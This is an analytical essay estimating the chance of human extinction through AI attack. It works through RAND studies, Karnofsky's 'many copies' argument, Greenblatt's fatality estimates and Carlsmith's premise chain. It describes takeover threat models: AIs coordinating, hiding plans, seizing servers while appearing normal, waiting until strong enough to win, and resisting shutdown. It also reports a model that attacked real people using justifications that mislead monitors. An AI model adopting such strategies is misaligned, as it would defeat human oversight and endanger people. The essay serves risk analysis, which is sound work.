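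Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. That is fair, but the hypothesis did worse than this summary might suggest. It held up in the nuclear case, but the pathogen case left it open and the geoengineering case may have refuted it. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, since a scenario can be worrying without being conclusive.

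The team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it

The last requirement matters because people supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that data centres need. An AI that killed most of humanity would probably lose its infrastructure before it could track down the survivors. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

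The study is limited because it mostly considers each threat separately. The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to kill nearly everyone, and that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The team could also examine only methods that people already know about. An AI that was better at science than any human might find others, so a failed search by three researchers is weaker evidence about such an AI than about one of roughly human ability.

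### How many survivors would be enough

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of them, the number left would be

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

which is roughly the population of a large city. Whether humanity would recover from that depends on its minimum viable population, the smallest population with a good chance of lasting for a long time. Biologists have to choose what counts as "good" and "long", for example a 95 per cent chance of lasting several centuries. Populations below the minimum tend to die out because a single bad harvest or a run of few births can finish them off, and because inbreeding makes later generations less healthy.

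Vermeer puts the minimum for humans at a few thousand. To leave fewer than 4,000 people alive, an attack would have to kill more than 99.99995 per cent of the population, or all but about one person in two million. Going from 99.99 per cent to that figure would raise the death toll by only about 0.01 per cent, but it could be the hardest part of the attack, because the last survivors would include the most remote or best-prepared people.

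The number of survivors can be misleading, however, because their circumstances also matter. If one person in 10,000 survived a disease through natural resistance, a town of 50,000 would be left with five people, who might never find another group. If the same 820,000 people lived on islands that had closed their ports in time, whole communities would survive with their families, farms and tools. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe could cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and left the rest unable to feed themselves or reproduce. The paper accepts that some possible catastrophes are large enough to do this.

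All of this assumes that the danger has passed. A few thousand people may be able to rebuild after a pandemic, but not if an AI is still attacking them.

### What changes once an AI is in control

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to the RAND study a month after it came out. It argued that people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its count killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had about 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. The bombing had killed roughly 0.01 per cent of the population, whereas the RAND scenarios require killing close to 100 per cent.

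The Observatory adds that once an AI has control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The limits that RAND found might then not matter. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle if the AI has to kill everyone before its power supply fails, but much less of one if it owns the power stations and has centuries to act.

The RAND team and the Observatory mostly discuss different situations. RAND examined an attack on a working society, in which people can notice the threat, isolate themselves and fight back. After a takeover, an AI would already control the physical systems on RAND's list and would have less need to hide. It could also make people maintain its equipment while it built machines to replace them. The only requirement left might be the objective of killing everyone. The RAND study is therefore good evidence that direct extermination is unlikely, but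 it provides little evidence about how likely a takeover is or how many people would survive one.

The Observatory's example doesn't show that a takeover is likely either. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army, and could govern through Dutch officials and police who stayed in their jobs. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting. An AI that frightened one government into surrendering would have to do the same to every other government, and then keep power permanently.

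### Winning by numbers

In many accounts of AI takeover, an AI improves itself into a superintelligence that is far better than any human at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons research, and that no human defence can stop. Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them.

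His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research on how to run more copies on each one. There might soon be billions of copies, each with the skills of a highly paid scientist or engineer.

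Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. If roughly as many skilled humans as there are AIs were on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, he says people on Earth would be right to worry. The attackers could pay, trick or threaten people into acting for them, and could operate robots and military equipment remotely.

Karnofsky also doubts that humans could switch the AIs off. Human allies could rent servers for them, or the AIs could take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. He thinks that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would not keep one another in check if they had more in common with each other than with humans and were willing to work together.

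This last condition carries much of the argument. Karnofsky openly assumes for the sake of the essay that AIs coordinate against humanity, whereas event A requires only one AI to attack. Suppose that a broad coalition of AIs takes part in one attack out of ten and wins 60 per cent of the time, while an AI or small group acting alone wins 2 per cent of the time. Then

P(S|A) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078

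or about 8 per cent. More than three quarters of that comes from the coalition, so an estimate of P(S|A) depends heavily on how likely AIs are to join forces. Copies of one model might find this fairly easy, since they would tend to reason alike, and the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in did work together. Models from rival developers may have less reason to trust each other, and some might side with humans.

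### What intelligence alone does not provide

A highly intelligent AI could still lack money, machines and allies. Sienicki and Sienicki treat intelligence as separate from resources and coordination, and they reject any simple inference from advanced intelligence to extinction. Their conditions for an autonomous AI to pose an existential risk also include access to outside systems, the ability to persist, and weak safeguards.

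An AI might design a better weapon in an afternoon, but building it in quantity would take suppliers, as well as factories and materials that already belong to someone. Experiments also take time, so faster thinking doesn't speed up every part of the work. An AI that tried to acquire what it needed in secret would leave traces such as payments, deliveries and unusual use of electricity.

An AI's limited ability to act in the physical world may be the constraint that changes fastest. RAND has warned policymakers that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. It expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. The greater worry is human-level general AI combined with large numbers of robots that are mobile, dexterous and able to run on their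 onboard computers.

The AI would also have to survive the human response. Today's leading models already run in several data centres, so shutting down one would not stop them, and a rogue system could try to copy itself to more places. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight it. Pulses and an internet shutdown would also damage systems that people need to organise a defence, so a government might hesitate until it was too late.

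People would be more likely to hesitate if they didn't know who was attacking. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to find out was who was behind it, since that would affect how other countries responded. An AI could gain time if governments blamed each other.

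An attack would face real obstacles, but humans may remove many of them voluntarily. Companies give AI systems money to spend, access to their networks and control of machinery because it is profitable. P(S|A) could therefore rise a great deal even if the AIs got no smarter. It could also fall if people used AI to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers could exploit them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can monitor and interrupt, but note that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control has become inadequate.

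### How far the relevant abilities have come

The best evidence is about breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network was small and weakly defended.

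The institute then built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

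That is very rapid progress for eight months, but the conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which matters a good deal for judging what a criminal could do with the public version but less for P(S|A), because nobody knows whether safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests would restrain a model attacking on its own initiative.

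Success was less complete in tests on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated Hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, Elite.

These abilities also spread quickly. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, though defenders can use it too.

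There is also some evidence on detection. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Reasoning that misdescribes the situation may mislead monitors that rely on it to find out what a model is doing.

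Other requirements for a successful attack remain largely untested. AISI has also studied persuasion, self-copying and escape from test environments, but each is only one part of what an attacker would need. No published evaluation comes close to testing whether an AI could hide a plan for months from people who were looking for it, hold on to computers during a worldwide effort to shut it down, or run power stations and chip factories without human workers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. That judgement came before the Zero Energy results, which are relevant to only part of it. Axios also lists long-term planning, hiding actions and resisting shutdown among the abilities that would have to improve a lot.

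Suppose a takeover requires an AI to break into critical systems, survive the human response, and gain enough physical power to win. Someone might have given these steps probabilities of 30, 20 and 20 per cent, each conditional on the steps before it, which makes the chance of a takeover 1.2 per cent. If the cyber results of 2026 persuade them to raise the first figure to 90 per cent, their estimate triples to 3.6 per cent. Further progress in hacking could then raise it to at most 4 per cent, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the other two steps, for which there is much less evidence.

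### Why timing links attack and success

An AI that can choose when to attack will consider its chances of success, so whatever affects its decision to attack also affects how likely the attack is to succeed. Estimating P(A) and P(S|A) separately and multiplying them leaves out this connection.

Karnofsky compares patient AIs to a rebel population that mostly avoids attacking the government until it sees a real chance of winning. In the meantime, the AIs behave well, and people give them more resources and responsibility. If such an AI attacks, it probably already has most of what it needs. But an AI that expects to be deleted whatever it does may attack while it is still weak.

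Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the most capable AI is desperate. It attacks at once and wins 5 per cent of the time. There is another 10 per cent chance that it is patient, attacking only if its probability of winning reaches 80 per cent, which happens three times in ten. Otherwise it never attacks. Then

P(A) = 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.13

P(A and S) = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.029

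so P(S|A) is 0.029 / 0.13, or about 22 per cent. The desperate AI accounts for most of the attacks and the patient one for most of the successes.

Now suppose that humans stop threatening to delete AIs, and that this makes the desperate AI patient but not peaceful. P(A) falls from 13 per cent to 6 per cent, but the probability of a successful attack rises from 2.9 per cent to 4.8 per cent. In this case, fewer attacks would be a bad sign. If people used the extra time to improve their defences, so that a patient AI reached an 80 per cent chance of winning only one time in ten, the probability of a successful attack would instead fall to 1.6 per cent.

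Early failures could also help by showing people what to guard against. But if one AI's attack failed, a different AI could still succeed later, and Karnofsky expects that scattered incidents would not stop the world from using AI.

AIs may also misjudge their chances. Suppose several AIs each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, but half of them estimate it at 30 per cent and the other half at 90 per cent. If they attack only when their estimate is above 80 per cent, just the overconfident ones will attack, and they will win 50 per cent of the time rather than the 90 per cent they expect. Caution about attacking therefore raises the probability that an attack succeeds, P(S|A), by less than it would if the AIs' estimates were accurate.

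The most serious mistake is to base P(A) and P(S|A) on different assumptions about which AIs would attack. A forecaster might put the chance of an attack at 13 per cent by including desperate AIs, then put the chance of success at 80 per cent by assuming that a clever AI would attack only when it was ready. The product is 10.4 per cent, more than three times the correct figure of 2.9 per cent.

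## Estimating whether an AI that had won would kill everyone

P(E|S) is the probability that every human dies, given that an AI attack has succeeded. Some successful attacks kill everyone directly. After the others, an AI controls a world that still has people in it, and the practical obstacles that RAND found matter much less. P(E|S) therefore depends mostly on whether the AI would have a reason to kill people or to spare them.

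### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them for resources. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. The Sun contains far more, but the AI can take both, and it has a reason to harvest living things as long as they yield more energy than harvesting them takes. If it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, Earth will freeze even if the AI never touches it.

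Soares's other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the AI even if humans alone would not. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on the essay argues instead that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that this would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

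Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI better than humans at everything could still gain by leaving less valuable work to them, which could make people worth more to it alive, as trading partners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, rejects this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He accepts the economic theory behind the argument but points out that the theory assumes both sides continue to exist. If a piece of land supports people whose work is worth 5 to the AI, and the AI's own machines could produce 50 on the same land, the AI gains more by taking the land than by trading with the people on it. Similarly, many horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

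All of this applies to a completely indifferent AI. Soares also believes that AIs are unlikely to care about people in the right way, but he treats that as a separate claim. Most of the disagreement about P(E|S) is over that second claim.

### How cheap it would be to spare everyone

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares's essay that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. Even a tiny preference for people to live, or to die, would therefore outweigh the gain. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend more than that on many things, including not killing strangers they hardly care about.

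Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how much an AI in control would give up by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks it would probably expand its industry very fast, which could boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials. To keep people alive, it might have to slow down while it built shelters and moved everyone into them. He thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. A few distant galaxies would drift out of reach in that time because the universe is expanding, but he estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Leaving Earth habitable would take more than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software (uploading) might take only a trillionth.

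Yudkowsky agrees that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. By his figures, Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Asking an AI to leave that light alone is like asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to. Similarly, an AI that could easily spare people would do so only if it cared about them at least a little or someone else gave it a reason to.

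Even then, the outcome depends on how the AI cares. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every human it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars, so the commenter expects it to give up a small part of the universe to spare them. But according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If sparing people means giving up a billionth of them, the AI loses four galaxies, or 400 billion stars if each has 100 billion, and it will kill everyone instead. Even a trillionth would be 400 million stars, fifty times as many as this AI would give up.

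Greenblatt has in mind a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to use some small share of its resources to keep people alive, however much it had. People often think this way, and few would wipe out an alien species for an extra galaxy. But an AI that simply adds up value across the universe would have to care about people quite a lot to give up four galaxies for them, so describing both kinds of concern as "slight" obscures the difference between them.

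### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt gives three conditions under which an AI might care slightly about people and still let its industry kill them.

The AI may be impatient. If it values everything 10 per cent less for each year of delay, a month's pause reduces the value of its plans by about 0.9 per cent, which is almost nine million times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place, because they care less about distant rewards and have more reason to accept a deal from humans now.

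Several AIs may also be racing each other. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by pausing its expansion for a month, but an AI with a rival could lose a large share of the universe by stopping to build shelters. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. The AIs could also agree to spare people and share the burden, if each trusted the others to keep the agreement.

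Finally, the AI may never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at small tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to their main business, and a very capable AI might be too. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely.

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them because someone else would reward it for doing so. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. More speculatively, it might be influenced by agents it will never meet. Some civilisation might run simulations of AIs that believe they have conquered their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because each side acts on its guess about the other without any contact. Soares thinks an AI might well store people's minds and sell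 them to aliens, but he finds the more speculative arguments confused. All of these possibilities also require someone who wants humans in particular to survive, and wants that more than anything else the AI could offer.

### Greenblatt's estimate step by step

Greenblatt thinks that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction and would, on average, kill about half of all people. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he explains unusually clearly where his numbers come from. He considers three causes of death.

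**Industrial expansion.** Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone would reward them. He puts the chance that a small motive is not enough at 20 per cent. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or about 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AIs would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. A motive that strong would usually overcome impatience or competition, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15 per cent, which raises the result to about 72 per cent. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, and this helps a little more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

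**An active wish to kill.** People feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might develop strange preferences about them, and satisfying these might involve killing people or changing them beyond recognition. It might also kill people to carry out a threat. Greenblatt thinks all of this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. He gives an 8 per cent chance of many deaths, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

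An AI might kill people during a takeover to improve its chances of winning or keeping power. Weaker AIs would have more reason to do so, because they would find it harder to secure victory any other way. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. But an AI might need human allies for a while and so avoid killing. Assuming that expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

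Adding the three chances of extinction gives 15 + 4 + 5 = 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. Adding them assumes that no world would have more than one cause sufficient for extinction. If the causes were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 per cent, which is a negligible difference given how rough the guesses are.

To find the expected share of people who die, Greenblatt assumes that about 35 per cent die in the worlds without extinction:

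0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is about 4.2 billion deaths. This is an average over very different outcomes, and the actual number could be close to zero or the entire population.

Greenblatt has revised his estimates more than once. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33 per cent likely. He later cut the 50 per cent to about 20, which put extinction below 20 per cent. Since publishing the notes he has become more pessimistic again, and now puts the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent and the chance of something close to extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. These changes came from rethinking the same arguments,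 not from experiments or new measurements, so it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 20 and 30 per cent.

### How likely is it that the AI would care at all?

The commenter who imagined the AI counting stars accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter's guesses for each reason are about 1 per cent for concern from training, 1 per cent for trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens.

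Lowering the chance that the AIs have a motive to spare people from 85 per cent to 10 per cent is enough to reverse the conclusion. Greenblatt himself believes that AIs with all the power and no such motive would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of expansion. At 10 per cent, extinction is about 90 per cent likely even before counting any other cause of death.

The commenter's main argument is that a takeover would be evidence that the AI does not care about people. For an AI to keep caring about people as it became far more intelligent, the developers would have to get a great deal right, and if they had, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a good reason to put the chance that it cares lower than for AIs in general, but 1 per cent seems too low to me. An AI can want power for many reasons and still have some concern for the people it takes power from, as human conquerors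 often have.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues, more hopefully, that training on human writing might leave AIs caring about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to let such a civilisation die out if saving it were safe and cost almost nothing. A commenter on that essay replies that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and endangered species. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because sparing them usually meant giving up land or money that somebody wanted, worth much more than a billionth of anyone's wealth. But it shows that people who sincerely care about something in general can still let it be destroyed.

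Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would do them much good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another. Just as someone who loves nature might want to remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might first want to edit them. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. Or it might upload everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first person to master that world could become its permanent dictator.

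Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. The wish-granting case ends in extinction, but in most of the others somebody is still alive. The argument therefore does more to show that survival could be horrible than that P(E|S) is high. Christiano replies that when people try to help others and find that their help is hated, they usually try something else. An AI that cared in this way could ask people whether they wanted to be edited.

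### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin accepts much of Greenblatt's approach but expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of humanity, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in zoo-like conditions. These figures include outcomes without a takeover. If AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

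Levin argues that people would fight back if an AI's industry began to destroy their environment. Either they would stop the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks human defences tend to fail all at once, so an AI strong enough to kill half of humanity would probably be strong enough to kill the rest. Hospitals hold down the death toll of an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it is defeated. Plane accidents show a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

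An obvious weakness of the plane comparison is that the passengers are all in one place, while humanity is spread over the whole planet. The RAND study suggests that a disease or a nuclear war could kill a very large share of people without killing everyone. Levin's argument is stronger for an AI that already has overwhelming power and wants to kill everyone. But such an AI would have little to fear from human resistance, so resistance would give it less reason to kill everyone.

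Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses as carefully as Greenblatt's argument requires. When today's AIs defy people, he says, it is often because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in that state might destroy humanity even if it lost a great deal by doing so. This is a fair challenge to any estimate based on billionths of the universe, although irrational AIs might also be worse at taking over.

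Most of the gap between the two estimates has a simpler source. Levin's 89 per cent is what one gets by counting only his two deadlier groups as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the middle group:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

On this reading, no AI takeover leaves nearly everyone alive. If 20 of Levin's 63 percentage points were instead takeovers of that kind, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 0.33 / 0.57, or about 58 per cent, close to Greenblatt's figure. Levin and Greenblatt could therefore agree almost exactly about how many people AI will kill and still disagree about P(E|S), because they disagree about how likely AI is to take power without killing many people.

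### Does the exact number matter?

Greenblatt says that few decisions should depend on whether extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely. In either case, humans lose control of their future, which he expects to be much worse as a result. Christiano similarly says that a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable.

Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain, when the chance is closer to even, may win their support by misleading them. I think this is right. Greenblatt's remark is good advice for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but anyone estimating the probability of extinction can't ignore a ninefold difference in one of the terms.

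### What would count as survival

Conditions for people who survived a takeover could vary widely. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, describes several possibilities. An AI might keep a thousand people in a space station forever, or shelter a thousand in a bunker until they could repopulate Earth. It might freeze everyone and revive them later. It might run a surveillance state in which people were otherwise much better off than today, or rule so lightly that most people hardly noticed. About 80 per cent of the 21 respondents did not regard disempowerment as doom, though that is too small a sample to tell us much about what people in general think.

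*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts an outcome near the comfortable end of this list. It argues that superintelligent AIs would have no use for people, and so no reason to mistreat them as farmers mistreat animals for profit. An AI's technology could also provide a lot for people from whatever resources it set aside for them. One respondent to the *Quick polls* survey expects the opposite, saying that people who are powerless, useless and in the way usually end up dead. In a reply to Greenblatt, Soares says that humans could at best hope for something like the life of zoo animals. How bad these lives would be compared with extinction is a question of value, but they all count as survival when estimating P(E|S).

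Other cases are harder to classify. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI, without people's informed consent, changes them in a way they would consider as bad as dying or turns them into extremely different people. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they approve of it. This counts as death because people would lose much of what they fear losing when they die, such as their own aims and attachments, even though their bodies were still alive. He also counts uploading as death if the person would object to it after thinking it over, but not if they agree to it.

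If extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, both cases are classified differently. People with rewired brains are still living humans, but no living humans would remain if everyone had chosen to be uploaded. Suppose that worlds with rewired people account for 3 of Greenblatt's 25 percentage points, and that worlds where everyone eventually agrees to be uploaded account for another 10 points not already counted in the 25. Under the biological definition, P(E|S) would then be 25 − 3 + 10 = 32 per cent.

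The estimate also needs a time limit. Greenblatt counts only extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. If people depended on an AI's protection, and there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year that it would permanently withdraw that protection and let them die, the chance of extinction would be about 26 per cent over 300 years and 95 per cent over 3,000. The chance would stay much lower if the AI valued human survival at the start and could keep its values from drifting.

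## Combining the estimates into one probability

The probability of extinction through AI aggression is P(A) × P(S|A) × P(E|S). Nobody knows any of these terms well, so the table shows how the product varies across the range of values that people defend. It uses three imaginary forecasters, whose numbers are illustrations, not estimates. All three forecasters assume that people build AI capable of threatening humanity. They count attacks before 2100 and deaths within 300 years of a takeover.

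| Imaginary forecaster | Chance of an attack | Chance it succeeds, given an attack | Chance everyone dies, given success | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 5% | 25% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 25% | 9% | 2.25% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 80% | 90% | 64% | 57.6% |

The pessimist's probability of extinction is more than 900 times the sceptic's, although their estimates of any single term differ by at most a factor of 16. Doubling any term doubles the product, so the terms that matter most are those on which estimates differ by the largest factor. For the sceptic and the pessimist, these are the chance of an attack and the chance of success. If the other terms stay at their middle values, raising either of these from 5 to 80 per cent multiplies the chance of extinction by 16, from about 0.4 to 6 per cent. Raising P(E|S) from 25 to 90 per cent multiplies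 it by only 3.6, from 2.25 to 8.1 per cent.

The middle forecaster's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of 2.7 on whether an AI would attack and on whether it would succeed, but by 3.6 on whether a victorious AI would kill everyone. They would do best to start by arguing about that last question, on which the middle forecaster and the sceptic already agree.

A reader who can't choose between the three rows might give each a one in three chance of being right. The reader's probability of extinction is then the average of the last column, about 20 per cent. Averaging each term separately and then multiplying would be a mistake. It gives 0.383 × 0.383 × 0.467, or about 7 per cent, because it ignores that if the pessimist is right about attacks, the pessimist is also right about the other two terms. Nearly all of the 20 per cent comes from the pessimist's row. A reader who gave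 that row a 5 per cent chance, and split the rest equally between the other two, would get about 4 per cent.

### Published chains of premises

Carlsmith published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2021. He gave each of his six premises a probability conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The numbers are, in order, for feasibility, incentives, the difficulty of building safe systems, harmful power-seeking, permanent disempowerment, and whether such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He put only a 40 per cent chance on safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. This was partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems and the threat of lawsuits and regulation to make companies careful.

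Carlsmith told readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His answer ranged from about 1 per cent with low values for the premises to about 40 per cent with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. If progress in the five years since the original estimate has made the first two premises certain, and the other probabilities stay the same, that estimate rises to about 10 per cent.

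The probabilities of Carlsmith's first five premises, which end in disempowerment, multiply to 5.4 per cent. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover. Multiplying the two gives a probability of extinction of about 1.4 per cent, which is lower than Carlsmith's own figure of 5 per cent because his figure is not a probability of extinction.

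Dung (2024) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He uses four premises: people can build AI capable of this, they will build it, some of it will be misaligned, and the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. He needs no separate premise about success, because he is discussing AI that is already capable of disempowering humanity. Any doubt about P(S|A) therefore has to go into the first premise. If each premise has a probability of 90 per cent, conditional on the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 66 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it drops to 41 per cent.

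A critic of the paper objected that "disempowerment" could describe people who receive under 1 per cent of the world's income but live very well, or people who live in permanent poverty and oppression. Dung answered that he mostly meant oppression or extinction. The objection still matters for anyone using a probability from his argument, because a reader who thinks people will probably live well but receive little of the world's income might accept all four premises without expecting anyone to die.

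The blogger Matthew Adelstein reached a much lower figure in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that could each prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance that all of them fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Adelstein multiplies five estimates to get a 2.6 per cent chance that AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gives a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, a 30 per cent chance that more sophisticated methods fail too, a 40 per cent chance that people don't shut the project down after some near misses, and an 80 per cent chance that the AI is then strong enough to kill or disempower everyone. Adelstein considers himself an optimist compared with others who have studied the subject, but he still finds 2.6 per cent outrageously high.

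### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. To see how much wording mattered, Grace and colleagues asked different groups one of three questions, each about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

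| Cause named in the question | Time span | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

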